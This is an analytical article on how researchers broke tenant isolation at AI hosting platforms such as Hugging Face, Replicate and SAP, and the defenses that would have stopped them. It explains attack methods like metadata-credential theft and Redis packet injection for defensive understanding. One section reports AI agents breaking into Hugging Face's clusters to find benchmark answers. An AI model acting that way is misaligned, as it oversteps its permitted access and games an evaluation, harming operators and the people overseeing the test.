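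Requiring the newer version without lowering the limit isn't enough either. Datadog's researchers tested this on a deliberately vulnerable web application. They could no longer trick the application into fetching the keys, but by running commands inside its pod, they could still request a token and use it to get the keys. Code in a malicious model could do the same.

Amazon's virtual machines have a default hop limit of 1, according to AWS's *How Instance Metadata Service Version 2 works*. In August 2020, AWS's *Amazon EKS now supports EC2 Instance Metadata Service v2* announced a limit of 2 for new and updated EKS nodes, because a limit of 1 prevented programs in containers from using the newer, safer version of the service. The higher limit also let any code in an ordinary pod obtain the node's keys.

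Few pods need those keys. Since 2019, operators have been able to give a pod its own IAM role with only the permissions its program needs. However, Amazon warns that such a pod can still get the node's keys unless the operator blocks access. Amazon recommends requiring IMDSv2 and setting the limit to 1, but advises a limit of 2 for applications that need the metadata service. An operator who wanted to keep one old application working could easily leave the service open to every pod on the node.

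Wiz does not give the settings on Hugging Face's nodes. Since the pod obtained the keys, either the older version of the metadata service was on, the hop limit was above 1, or the pod used the node's own network, in which case a hop limit gives no protection.

Operators can also block the metadata address with a network rule. Datadog recommends starting with this because one rule can cover a whole cluster. SCHUTZWERK adds that some network software does not apply such rules to the metadata address, so operators should test them. It also warns that developers who administer their own part of a cluster may be able to delete the rule, though this matters less on a platform where customers only upload models.

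Some defaults have become stricter. Nodes running Amazon Linux 2023 require IMDSv2 by default, according to AWS's *Upgrade from Amazon Linux 2 to Amazon Linux 2023*. Their hop limit is 1 if Amazon manages the nodes and the operator supplies no launch template (a file of machine settings), and 2 if the template specifies a custom system image. Karpenter, which adds and removes nodes automatically, lowered its default hop limit from 2 to 1 to keep pods from reaching IMDS, according to its *v1 Migration* guide.

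Responsibility for the open setting is still disputed, as it is for Ray's missing login. Wiz called it a common misconfiguration or insecure default. SCHUTZWERK calls it a design flaw, because each part works as its makers intended but the combination lets one pod read another's secrets. Amazon told SCHUTZWERK that the behavior was intended and not a vulnerability. The answer made little practical difference to Hugging Face, which ran strangers' code and could have closed the route with existing settings.

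### A registry that any build could overwrite

In the second attack, on Spaces, the researchers did not need a pickle file. They first put their code in the part of the Dockerfile that runs when the container starts, but found this environment "quite restrictive and isolated". They then moved the code to a step that runs while Hugging Face builds the container image.

The build machine was less isolated. The researchers listed its network connections and found one to an internal container registry, a server that stores images. The build process sent each finished part of their image there. The registry also held other customers' images, and the researchers could download or replace any of them.

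Wiz blamed "insufficient scoping" and recommended requiring authentication even for internal registries. A login alone might not have helped, because the build machine has to upload images, and a customer's code running on it might have been able to use the machine's credentials. Hugging Face also needed authorization for each build, such as a temporary credential limited to writing that customer's image.

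If an attacker replaced the image of a popular Space with a copy containing their own code, and Hugging Face later started the Space from that copy, the code would run inside the victim's container. It could read the Space's passwords and whatever visitors entered. The tight isolation between running Spaces would not prevent this, because the attacker's code would already be inside the victim's container. As with models in MLflow, checking each image against a fingerprint kept elsewhere would have guarded against this.

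### What did the researchers show?

The evidence is strongest for the early steps of each attack. The most alarming claim, access to other customers' private models, is an inference from the secrets the researchers obtained.

| Claim | Basis in Wiz's main account |
|---|---|
| A customer's model could run commands in the Inference API | Shown with a working shell |
| The node's keys gave access to the cluster | Shown by listing its pods |
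| That access exposed secrets | Shown, without details of what the secrets opened |
| A build could read and overwrite other customers' images | Reported as possible, with no example of a changed customer image |
| An attacker could read other customers' private models | Inferred from the secrets |
| An attacker could tamper with other customers' Spaces | Inferred from write access to the registry |

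Wiz's descriptions differ on whether the researchers reached other customers' private models. Its main account says that they compromised the entire service and "could gain" cross-tenant access. The discussion of secrets there says only that secrets in shared environments may often lead to such access. A shorter Wiz summary says the researchers did reach other customers' models, Spaces and datasets, but it gives no additional steps to support this.

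How much an attacker could have read depends on whether the secrets included a password that the service used to fetch every private model, or only passwords for individual customers' storage. The researchers may have chosen not to open other customers' data for ethical reasons, so the lack of a demonstration doesn't mean access was impossible.

The main account also describes the researchers as using "container escape techniques". That phrase usually means a program has broken out of its container onto the host machine, for example through a kernel flaw or excessive privileges. Here the code could stay in its container and obtain the node's credentials over the network, so a fully updated kernel would not have stopped the attack. Running each model in its own virtual machine would not have stopped it either if that machine could still reach the node's metadata service.

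### Hugging Face's reply

Hugging Face acknowledged "shortcomings of our sandboxed compute environments" and said it had resolved all issues related to the exploit. It didn't say whether its stricter separation of the systems that run models included a hop limit, or whether it had changed the registry's permissions. Its reply focused on pickle, which the attack through Spaces didn't use. Even if Hugging Face had removed pickle, any other code that got into a pod could still have reached the metadata service.

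By then, Hugging Face had become a Wiz customer and was using Wiz's products to find known flaws and unsafe cloud settings. It had also built tools on top of those products that fixed some problems automatically, mainly in Spaces. Wiz wrote that Hugging Face was also checking that the fixes were sufficient through its annual penetration test, in which hired testers try to break in.

Both companies therefore had reasons to present the research as a successful partnership, and Wiz was describing the kind of weakness its product is meant to find. The basic account of the first attack is still credible because Hugging Face confirmed that the researchers had run their own code on its systems. The claim that Hugging Face had fixed everything has less support because neither company published retest results.

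### The Spaces secrets of May 2024

Less than two months later, Hugging Face told customers that it had detected unauthorized access to Spaces. Customers store their applications' passwords and API keys as Spaces secrets. According to ITPro's *Hugging Face issues warning after detecting 'unauthorized access' to its Spaces platform*, the company suspected that an intruder had accessed some of these secrets, and the number of affected users was unconfirmed.

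SecurityWeek's *Secrets Exposed in Hugging Face Hack* reports that Hugging Face revoked the tokens it found in the affected secrets, notified users and advised them to replace their keys. Hugging Face could revoke only its own tokens, so a customer who had stored a password for another company's database would have had to change it there.

The break-in affected the same product as the registry flaw, but that doesn't show the two were connected. Spaces secrets can leak in other ways, such as through a stolen staff password or a bug in the software that stores them.

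### The intrusion of July 2026

A later break-in went much further into Hugging Face's systems, and it started with a dataset instead of a model. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that a malicious dataset ran code on one of the machines that process uploads. It did this through a feature that runs a program supplied with a dataset and a flaw that made the software treat text in a configuration file as instructions. The attacker then gained node-level control, collected cloud and cluster credentials, and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend.

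The attacker reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials used by Hugging Face's services. When Hugging Face published its disclosure on July 16, it was still checking whether the intrusion had affected customer or partner data. It had found no sign of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces, and it had checked container images and published software packages and found them clean.

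AI agents carried out the intrusion. Hugging Face did not know at first which model the agents ran on, but Fortune (2026) later identified them as OpenAI models searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers to a benchmark called ExploitGym. OpenAI said the models were trying to solve the evaluation and had no malicious intent. Anyone who uploaded the same dataset could have run code on the same machines, whatever their intent.

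The attack lasted from July 9 to 13 and involved about 17,600 actions, most of which failed, according to Fortune. Hugging Face said that such agents can try more routes than earlier attackers and switch faster when one fails. This makes obscurity a weaker defense. In 2024, Wiz's researchers were briefly delayed because they didn't know a cluster's name, but an agent can keep guessing the name or look for it elsewhere with little effort.

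Both intrusions went from an uploaded file to code running on a worker and then to cluster credentials, though they may have exploited different weaknesses. Wiz's researchers got the node's identity from the metadata service, whereas Hugging Face did not explain in its disclosure how the 2026 attacker gained control of the node. The stricter separation that Hugging Face described in 2024 applied to the systems that run models, so it may have worked there while leaving the dataset machines exposed.

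Hugging Face closed both routes through which the dataset had run code, rebuilt the compromised nodes and replaced the affected credentials. It also tightened the rules on what its clusters may run and changed its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes, even on weekends. As a precaution, it advised users to replace their access tokens and review recent activity on their accounts.

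## How did a malicious model reach the shared request queue on Replicate?

Code in a malicious model reached Replicate's request queue by inserting commands into a database connection that another container had already authenticated. Researchers at Wiz reported the weakness in January 2024 and published it in May, about a month after publishing their work on Hugging Face. They do not report gaining control of the node or the Kubernetes cluster, but they could read and change requests from customers' applications.

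### Why a Cog model is a program

Replicate's customers package their models with Cog, so they don't have to write a Dockerfile. According to Replicate's *Cog* (2026), the customer lists the Python version, libraries and system software in a configuration file, and Cog builds a Docker image from the list. Cog also adds a web server that passes each request's input to the customer's Python function and returns the result.

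Cog checks that inputs and outputs match the types the customer declared, such as an image or a number. It doesn't restrict what the function does in between, so a function meant to color old photographs could also list the machine's files or open network connections.

Wiz's *The risk in malicious AI models* describes how the researchers built a malicious Cog container, uploaded it to Replicate and used the platform's interface to run commands in it as root.

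### Which barriers held?

The container ran in a pod on a Kubernetes cluster in Google's cloud. The pod was not privileged, meaning that Replicate had not given it broad rights over the node, so the researchers could not easily use their root access inside the container to take over the node.

The pod also had no service account, the identity a pod uses to send requests to the central Kubernetes server. The researchers couldn't communicate with that server at all, whereas on Hugging Face they had used the node's identity to list pods and obtain secrets. Wiz doesn't mention the node's metadata service, which had supplied the credentials on Hugging Face, so it is unclear whether Replicate had blocked access to that service.

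The third barrier was a password on the database that held the queue. The researchers searched for the password and didn't find it.

### A neighbor's connection

The researchers listed the container's network connections and found one that belonged to a program they couldn't see. They concluded that their container shared a network namespace with another container but had its own view of running programs.

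Containers in a Kubernetes pod normally share a network, and Red Hat notes that operators often use this to put a helper container beside the main program, for example to manage its network traffic. This is safe enough if the operator trusts both containers, but on Replicate one of them held a stranger's code. Wiz says development teams often don't know about the shared network, and it had already built a public hacking exercise around the problem.

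Wiz doesn't say what the neighboring container was for. Its connection to the queue suggests that it collected requests and passed them to the model. In May 2024, Replicate still listed a built-in worker in *Cog* that could collect requests from a queue, but the connection the researchers found belonged to the separate container. This separation prevented the customer's code from reading the neighbor's files or finding the password there, although the code could still reach the neighbor's traffic over their shared network.

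The researchers needed special privileges to read that traffic. Linux divides the powers of root into capabilities, which an operator can grant or remove individually. The container had two that a model does not ordinarily need: CAP_NET_RAW, which lets a program capture network packets and write its own, and CAP_NET_ADMIN, which lets it change network settings.

Replicate may have granted CAP_NET_RAW without deciding to. Kyverno's *Drop CAP_NET_RAW*, a ready-made rule for Kubernetes clusters, says the capability is on by default and lets a container forge packets. A Tenable security checklist says that Docker turns it on and that ideally every container should drop it. CAP_NET_ADMIN is not one of Docker's defaults, so a person or a tool probably added it.

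With these rights, the researchers captured the neighbor's traffic, which was unencrypted. They recognized commands for Redis, a database that keeps its data in memory and often serves as a queue, and the server's hostname confirmed that it was Redis.

### How did the researchers avoid the password?

The researchers first tried to open their own connection to Redis, but Redis required a password. Redis checks the password only once per connection. The neighbor had already supplied it, so Redis would run any further command that arrived on the neighbor's connection.

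The connection used TCP, the internet's usual method for carrying a stream of data. TCP identifies a connection by the address and port at each end, and numbers the data so that the receiver can put packets in order. If a packet has the right addresses and ports and the next number in the sequence, the receiver adds its contents to the stream, regardless of which program wrote it.

An attacker elsewhere on the internet would have to guess the number and forge the sender's address. Inside the pod, both were easy to get:

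1. The researchers watched the neighbor's connection to learn its ports and its current position in the stream.
2. They used a public tool to send a packet that contained a Redis command and looked like the neighbor's next piece of data.
3. The Redis server accepted the packet as part of the stream and ran the command with the neighbor's rights.
4. The reply went to the pod's address, where the researchers could capture it.

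They first sent Redis a command that only returns information about the server. When it worked, they knew they could use the database without the password.

The password had still blocked new connections. However, Redis warns in its security guide that the password is sent unencrypted and does not protect against eavesdropping. An attacker in the pod could therefore also have waited for the neighbor to reconnect and captured the password. According to the same guide, Redis is meant for trusted clients in trusted environments, much as Ray is. The neighbor was a trusted client, but it shared its network with an untrusted program.

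### What was in the queue?

Requests wait in the queue until a machine is ready to run the requested model. The researchers concluded that this Redis server handled requests and responses for several customers. Each request named the model and contained the customer's input, some information about the user and a webhook address for status updates, which customers can set in Replicate's client software.

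The researchers redirected a request's webhook to their own server. The queue used a Redis feature that lets programs add entries but not edit existing ones, so they inserted a short script for Redis to run. The script found the request they wanted, removed it, replaced the webhook address and put the request back in the queue.

The researchers' server then received one message with the request's input and another with the model's output. The researchers also showed that their server could change the output. They had put the server on the public internet in case Replicate's systems could not connect to their pod. This may also have made the messages harder to notice, since customers' webhooks normally point to outside addresses.

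Suppose a clinic's software sends doctors' notes to a private model on Replicate and gets back summaries. An attacker with this access could read the notes and remove a drug allergy from a correct summary before the clinic received it. Checking the model's files against a fingerprint, which guards against a replaced model in MLflow, would not detect this tampering because the model's weights would be unchanged.

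### What does a test on their own account prove?

The researchers planned to prove cross-tenant access by changing a request that belonged to a second account of their own. The method they describe did not rely on that account's password or cooperation. Unless Replicate treated the account differently from others, the same script would have worked on another customer's request in the same queue. The researchers could therefore get strong evidence of cross-tenant access without redirecting anyone else's data.

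The test doesn't show how many customers were at risk. Wiz says an attacker could have reached the prompts and results of all Replicate customers, but in its step-by-step account it says only that the server handled multiple customers. It doesn't explain how the researchers knew this or say whether Replicate had other queues.

Wiz also warns that an attacker could have altered prompts and sent questions to private models. It doesn't report trying either, but both would have required only small additions to what the researchers did. A script that can replace a request's webhook address can usually replace its input too, and a script that can return a request to the queue can probably add a new one. An attacker could have learned a lot about a private model by questioning it, but could not have copied its weights from the queue, which held requests and responses rather than model files.

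A later press report, TechTarget's *Wiz researchers hacked into leading AI infrastructure providers* (2024), makes the larger claim that the researchers accessed sensitive customer data on Hugging Face, Replicate and a third platform, SAP AI Core. The report covers a conference talk about the three platforms and quotes Wiz's Hillai Ben-Sasson as saying that the researchers accessed "millions of confidential AI artifacts", such as models, datasets and code.

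That is hard to reconcile with Wiz's statement that no customer data was compromised at Replicate. The researchers may have seen other customers' entries while working out what the queue was for, and Wiz may not count that as a compromise. But the quotation gives one total for three platforms, and the artifacts it lists differ from what the researchers found in Replicate's queue. Wiz's own account of Replicate is more specific and is better evidence of what happened there.

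### Which single change would have stopped the attack?

Replicate could have stopped the attack at any step after the first without changing the others. It could not have blocked the first step, because running customers' code is the service it sells.

| Step in the attack | What made it possible | Change that would have stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| Run commands in a container | Customers upload programs | None, short of refusing customers' code |
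| See the neighbor's connection | Both containers were in one pod | Put them in separate pods |
| Capture and forge packets | The model's container had network capabilities | Remove the capabilities |
| Understand the traffic and insert commands | The connection was unencrypted | Encrypt it between the neighbor and Redis |
| Reach another account's request | One login gave access to many customers' requests | Give each tenant a separate queue and login |
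| Redirect the input and output | Replicate's systems trusted the address in the queue | Sign each request when it enters the queue and check the signature later |

Removing the capabilities would probably have been the easiest change, since few models would need them. Two levels of Kubernetes' *Pod Security Standards* restrict capabilities. The Baseline level prevents operators from adding either capability, but it doesn't remove those that the container software grants by default. It would have blocked CAP_NET_ADMIN but could have left CAP_NET_RAW, which was probably enough for the attack.

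The Restricted policy requires containers to drop every capability and lets them add back only the one for using low-numbered ports. It also forbids running as root. Kubernetes recommends it for security-critical applications and less trusted users, so it suits models uploaded by strangers, though some customers' containers might need changes before they would run.

Encryption would have protected the connection only if it started inside the neighboring container. Some operators use a separate helper container to encrypt a pod's outgoing traffic, but the data then travels unencrypted from the main program to the helper over the shared network, where the researchers could still have captured it. The neighboring container would also have had to verify the database's identity, because an attacker with CAP_NET_ADMIN might have been able to redirect the connection to an imitation database.

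Redis has supported encryption and separate users with limited permissions for years, but both are optional. Limited permissions would have helped only if Replicate had also divided the queue. The neighbor had to collect requests for the model it served, so if all tenants' requests were in one list, its login had to have access to everyone's. With a separate list and login for each tenant, the researchers' commands would have reached only requests for their own models.

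Stronger isolation from the node might have made no difference. Wiz's Ami Luttwak told TechTarget that containers are not a secure enough barrier between tenants. Sandboxes such as gVisor and Kata Containers provide a stronger barrier, but under Kubernetes they usually enclose a whole pod. The model and its neighbor would have been inside the same sandbox and still shared a network. To benefit from a sandbox, Replicate would also have had to move the neighbor out of the pod.

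### What did Replicate fix?

Wiz says that Replicate promptly addressed the problem with "new mitigations" and that customers didn't need to do anything. It doesn't list the changes but refers readers to a post by Replicate. The Hacker News reported in May 2024 that Replicate had addressed the flaw, and TechTarget reported in August that all three companies had fixed the weaknesses.

The fixes evidently left a shared queue in place. *Breaking Out Of The AI Cage* (Ben-Sasson and Riancho, 2025) describes a later container escape, through a new exploit, that exposed a password and led back to a central Redis database.

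Wiz says no customer data was compromised, while The Hacker News says only that there is no evidence that anyone used the flaw to compromise customer data. Neither explains what Replicate checked. An earlier attacker who used the same method would have been hard to find in the database's list of connections, because the inserted commands arrived on the neighbor's own connection. Replicate might have found a changed webhook address if it kept a separate record of each request as the customer submitted it.

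## Did other hosting platforms fail the same way, or did it take new exploits?

SAP's AI platform failed much as Hugging Face and Replicate did in 2024. A customer's code ran where it was meant to run, then got past weak settings. Google's Vertex AI had a different weakness, in the software that customers use to upload models. Researchers used a new exploit to escape their containers on several other platforms, but what they could reach afterward still depended on how each platform had set up its machines and passwords.

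### SAP AI Core

SAP, the German business-software company, runs AI Core as a service for training and using models. Customers connect it to their own cloud storage and databases, so it holds passwords for those systems. Wiz's *SAPwned* describes how researchers reached those passwords in early 2024, starting from a customer account with basic permissions.

The researchers gave SAP a file describing a training job, and SAP started a pod to run it. An admission controller, which checks the settings of each new pod, prevented the container from running as root. A helper container running Istio, a tool for managing network traffic, also kept the researchers from exploring SAP's internal network from the pod.

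The admission controller did not block two settings. One let the researchers see into the helper container from their own, and there they found an access token for Istio's central server. The other let them run their program under any user ID except root's, so they chose 1337, the ID Istio uses. The pod's traffic rules exempted that ID, so the researchers could connect to the internal network without restriction.

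Several services there required no login. A log server exposed its configuration, including Amazon keys that gave access to a large store of logs. Six shared file systems contained code and training data in folders labeled by customer number. The most useful find was Tiller, the server for the software installer Helm, which exposed passwords for SAP's stores of container images and software packages.

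Tiller also accepted instructions to install software. The researchers used it to start a pod with administrator rights over the whole Kubernetes cluster, which let them read the secrets that customers had stored. In the example Wiz gives, they read their own account's passwords for Amazon, SAP's HANA database and Docker Hub in plain text. As with the second account at Replicate, this is good evidence that other customers' secrets were also readable, unless SAP stored those differently.

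SAP relied on one barrier at the edge of the pod. The services behind it trusted anyone who got past it, much as Ray trusts anyone inside its cluster.

SAP fixed one flaw and replaced the affected passwords by February 16, 2024, about three weeks after Wiz's report. By February 28, the researchers had bypassed that fix using two more flaws, which Wiz doesn't describe. SAP deployed the remaining fixes on May 15. The steps Wiz does describe needed no novel exploit, and stricter pod rules or logins on the internal services would have stopped them.

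### A storage name that anyone could predict

The Vertex AI attack began outside the victim's account. An attacker needed only their own Google Cloud project and the victim's project ID, which is often public, according to *Pickle in the Middle* by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks.

When a customer uploaded a model, Google's Python toolkit first copied it to a bucket, a named storage area from which Vertex AI would collect it. If the customer hadn't chosen a bucket, the toolkit built a name from the project ID and the region. Bucket names are unique across Google Cloud, so if an attacker worked out the name and created the bucket first, the toolkit would find the attacker's bucket. It checked whether the bucket existed but not who owned it, so it copied the victim's model there.

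The attacker then had about two and a half seconds to replace the model before Vertex AI collected it. Unit 42's researchers set up a small program that Google's cloud ran whenever a file arrived. In their test, the program swapped the model after 1.4 seconds, and Vertex AI read the replacement about a second later. The replacement was a pickle file, so its code ran when the victim deployed the model.

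That code requested a token from the metadata service, much as the malicious model on Hugging Face had done. The token belonged to an account in the Google-run project that hosted the deployment, and it had the broadest scope Google Cloud offers. With it, the researchers could copy other models deployed in the same project, list the names of the victim's database tables and read internal logs. They worked in their own test environment and don't say whether such a project ever holds several customers' models, so they proved cross-tenant access only between the attacker and the victim whose upload was hijacked.

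The attack didn't work if the victim had named a bucket or had already used the default one in that region. On March 31, 2026, Google released a fix that added a random value to the bucket's name, and on April 15 it released another that made the toolkit check who owned the bucket.

Google had already dealt with this type of error in Vertex AI Experiments. NVD's *CVE-2026-2473 Detail* describes the predictable bucket names there, and GCVE (2026) dates that record to February 20, two weeks before Unit 42 reported the new flaw in the upload code. Customers could avoid the upload flaw by setting a bucket name, so it is closer to an insecure default than to a novel exploit. Stronger containers would not have helped, since the victim deployed the malicious file, but a token with narrower permissions would have limited what the file's code could do.

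### One new exploit, three results

In 2024 Wiz's researchers did find a novel exploit, in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which connects containers to NVIDIA's GPUs. The toolkit checked a set of file locations in the customer's image and then attached them one by one, but attaching one could change where the next one led. According to Wiz, a malicious image could use this to make the toolkit attach the host machine's files inside its container.

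Nobody had reported the flaw, so hosting platforms could not have patched it. Every major AI platform the researchers tested was susceptible, according to the abstract of the resulting talk, reproduced in cysecstream's *Black Hat USA 2025 Breaking Out of AI* (2026). In a related talk, *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, Ben-Sasson and Riancho (2025) compared three of these platforms: Replicate, DigitalOcean and Microsoft's Azure. They reported one minor impact, one case in which their movement through the systems alerted defenders, and one complete takeover.

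At Replicate, the escape gave the researchers access to the node's files, including the information Linux keeps about running programs. Through these files they found a password for the central Redis database, which queued requests for many models. They had not found this password in their earlier attack, but now they could log in directly. Ben-Sasson and Riancho describe the potential impact as access to prompts and outputs from both private and public models.

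The new exploit bypassed the pod's barriers, but the shared database spread the damage from one node to many customers. Separate queues and passwords for each tenant would have prevented that spread and would also have limited the earlier attack. According to a conference site's summary of the talk by Ben-Sasson and Riancho, the exposure at Replicate was limited and the company detected it.

DigitalOcean's GPU service, Paperspace, fared worse. The node's files included credentials for a Kubernetes cluster of 727 nodes. The researchers used these credentials to look up a pod and fetch a secret. They concluded that they could reach customers' models, source code and secrets. The pod in their slides has Riancho's name in its label, so the secret they showed was probably their own.

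An ordinary node identity can also read the secrets of pods on its node, so this example alone doesn't show how much the credentials could access. But the researchers call them "strong", and the conference summary describes access to all tenants' data. If that is right, DigitalOcean had left credentials for the whole cluster on a machine that ran customers' containers. Credentials limited to one node would have confined the same escape to the customers on that node.

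According to the summary, the researchers got no cross-tenant access on Azure. A design described in earlier research by Unit 42 may explain this. In the part of Azure Container Instances that Unit 42 studied, Microsoft put each customer's containers on a separate virtual machine and treated that machine as the boundary between tenants. Someone who escaped from a container would reach a machine with no other customer on it. Microsoft may have changed this design by the time of the NVIDIA research, but the reported result is consistent with it.

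### Leaving the container and reaching other customers

An escape and a cross-tenant breach can have different causes. In *Attacking Cloud Service Providers*, senyuuri recommends classifying a breach by the boundary whose failure exposed another tenant's data, rather than the first one the attacker crossed. The example given is ChaosDB, an attack on Microsoft's Cosmos DB that started in a Jupyter notebook. The attackers' code escaped the notebook's container and removed the firewall rules around it. It then reached a cluster that managed more than 500 databases behind one shared certificate, which was the last barrier between customers.

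By that test, the decisive weakness at Replicate was the shared queue, and at DigitalOcean it was the cluster credentials. The exploit still mattered, because without it the researchers would have had to find another way onto the node. But operators can't patch a flaw they don't know about, while they can remove a powerful credential from a node before anyone discovers an escape.

Platform operators should also expect more escapes. NVIDIA's first patch for its Container Toolkit was incomplete, and version 1.17.4 later closed the hole. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* describes a second, simpler container escape through the same toolkit, which Wiz reported in May 2025. NVIDIA published a security bulletin about it that July. *CUDA de Grâce* (Palmiotti and Lovejoy, 2025), a talk from IBM's security research team, presented an exploit for NVIDIA's GPU driver that allowed both container escapes and cross-tenant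 attacks.

Black Hat's *Lost in Normalization* (2026) describes a later attack that broke a stronger boundary, in the GPU version of Azure Container Instances. The attack needed a misconfiguration and two new flaws, whereas one new exploit had not been enough to reach other customers in the earlier test. The misconfiguration let the researchers obtain the code of a sensitive internal component, where they found both flaws. By combining the flaws, they could steal other tenants' passwords for private image stores and gain permission to change images that the service itself used. Microsoft retired the service shortly after the disclosure.

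### Do published breaks give a fair picture?

Security researchers usually publish only their successful attacks. Nobody can calculate the platforms' failure rate from these reports, because the number of unsuccessful attempts is unknown. The Azure result in the NVIDIA talk is a rare exception, and it might not have appeared if the same exploit had failed everywhere.

Most of the detailed cases also come from one company, Wiz, which published the research on Hugging Face, Replicate, SAP and DigitalOcean. *Push-Pull-Pwn*, a talk by two Wiz researchers (Ben-Sasson and Ohfeld, 2026), drew on cases at Alibaba Cloud, IBM Cloud, SAP, Hugging Face and Azure. A single team tends to try methods that have worked before. At Hugging Face, Wiz's researchers worked from their own list of common weaknesses in Amazon's Kubernetes service. The cases may therefore resemble each other partly because of where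 this team tends to look.

Other teams have found similar problems. ERNW (2026), a German security company, demonstrated attacks that broke the separation between tenants in Kubernetes through Istio, Traefik and Kubeflow, a set of machine-learning tools. One attack gave administrator rights over the cluster. The failures are therefore unlikely to be specific to Wiz's methods, although ERNW's results, like Wiz's, are successful attacks.

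The closest thing to a wider sample comes from *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026). Their firm, SemiAnalysis, rates companies that rent out GPUs, and between April and July 2026 it extensively tested 32 clusters from 25 providers. It chose them for a ranking, not because it had already broken into them. Using only published flaws and configuration checks, the testers read other tenants' data, escaped from containers and, at one provider, ran code in another tenant's environment.

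That provider let tenants share a Kubernetes control plane and nodes, against the advice of the Kubernetes developers. Some of its software was more than two years out of date, network rules were missing, and the kubelet on every node was reachable from the internet. The testers found three possible routes to another tenant and built a working attack using one of them in an afternoon. They tried it only against a second tenant of their own.

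A different provider separated customers' monitoring data only in the dashboard display. The access key behind the testers' dashboard could retrieve every customer's data, including that of banks and a national intelligence agency. Anyone with the key could query the data directly, so changing the display would not have fixed the problem.

Nanos and colleagues don't say how many of the 25 providers failed each check, so their work doesn't give a rate either. Providers also had to supply the clusters, and the worst may have declined. Still, the results point to a bias in the opposite direction, since conferences prefer new exploits and published talks may therefore overstate how often an attacker needs one.

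Defenders detected the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, so this case avoids the selection bias that arises when researchers choose which attacks to present. Nanos and colleagues report that the cluster involved had no rule to reject pods that requested broad rights over their node, so it lacked another setting that would have limited the attacker after entry.

### Who says their isolation held?

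In November 2025 researchers disclosed three flaws in runc, a program that many platforms use to start containers. AWS's *CVE-2025-31133, CVE-2025-52565, CVE-2025-52881* (2025) says the flaws posed no cross-customer risk on Amazon's cloud, because AWS "does not utilize containers to isolate customers from each other". AWS still updated runc across its services and advised customers who relied on containers within their own systems to do the same.

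This account comes from the company's description of its design, not from an independent attack. It is plausible because a flaw in runc can't by itself let an attacker out of a virtual machine. However, it doesn't cover errors elsewhere, such as the storage flaw in Vertex AI, which allowed access across customers without a container escape.

Some smaller providers also ran containers inside virtual machines. On several of them, Nanos and colleagues escaped from a container using the toolkit flaw that NVIDIA had fixed a year earlier, but they gained root only on the virtual machine, not the physical host. They didn't try to break out of the virtual machine, so the test doesn't show how well it would have resisted a further attack.

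### What does stronger isolation cost?

A GPU server often has eight GPUs. If eight customers need one GPU each, a platform that separates them with containers can fit them all on one server. A platform that gives every customer a dedicated server needs eight servers, and 56 of the 64 GPUs sit idle unless those customers rent them too. Virtual machines are a compromise because customers can share a server while each has a separate kernel, but the platform then has to make the GPUs work inside the virtual machines.

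Fly.io, a cloud company that runs every customer's container in its own virtual machine, found it expensive to isolate customers who used GPUs. A GPU moves data directly in and out of a machine's memory while running whatever the customer gives it, and Fly.io's security team was "terrified", according to *We Were Wrong About GPUs*. The company put GPU customers on separate servers, which were used far less than its ordinary ones and were therefore less cost-effective. It also paid two outside firms for large security assessments.

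Fly.io could have launched much sooner by following NVIDIA's advice and running customers' containers on a standard Kubernetes cluster, where they would have shared a kernel. It could also have used a conventional virtual-machine system that NVIDIA's software supported. Instead, it spent months trying and failing to make NVIDIA's drivers divide GPUs among its own lightweight virtual machines, so part of the delay arose because it wanted machines that start in milliseconds.

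Without divided GPUs, Fly.io couldn't offer developers a small, cheap share of one. It gave customers whole GPUs instead, and later doubted that enough customers would have bought a cheaper product. *Shared-GPU Security Learnings from Fly.io* (Braun, 2025) discusses risks that remained even with whole GPUs, including attacks between devices in the same server and changes to a GPU's built-in software that might outlast one customer's rental. The company also discovered that data-center staff had installed cables linking GPUs without permission.

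Sandboxes such as gVisor cost less than dedicated machines, but Wiz found that the first NVIDIA toolkit flaw affected gVisor too. The toolkit attached the host's files while setting up the container, so the sandbox didn't keep them out of it. The researchers' method for then taking over the host didn't always work unchanged. Wiz recommends that platforms with many tenants use at least one strong barrier, such as virtualization.

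A customer who rents an entire physical server still shares the data center with other customers. In *Too Close to the Metal*, Katchinskiy and Kadkoda (2026) rented GPU servers and used them to get into shared storage, the high-speed network between machines, and the controllers that manage the hardware. In one of the SemiAnalysis tests, the provider had set two of the security keys for its high-speed network incorrectly, and the testers could list 532 machine names and connection points, some of which belonged to other customers.

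Some servers also have a network card with its own processor and operating system, which providers use to keep tenants' traffic apart. Nanos and colleagues found at least one server from which a customer could have reached the card's internal computer. Erasing the server's disk doesn't erase the card, so a provider also has to reinstall the card's software before giving a dedicated server to a new customer.
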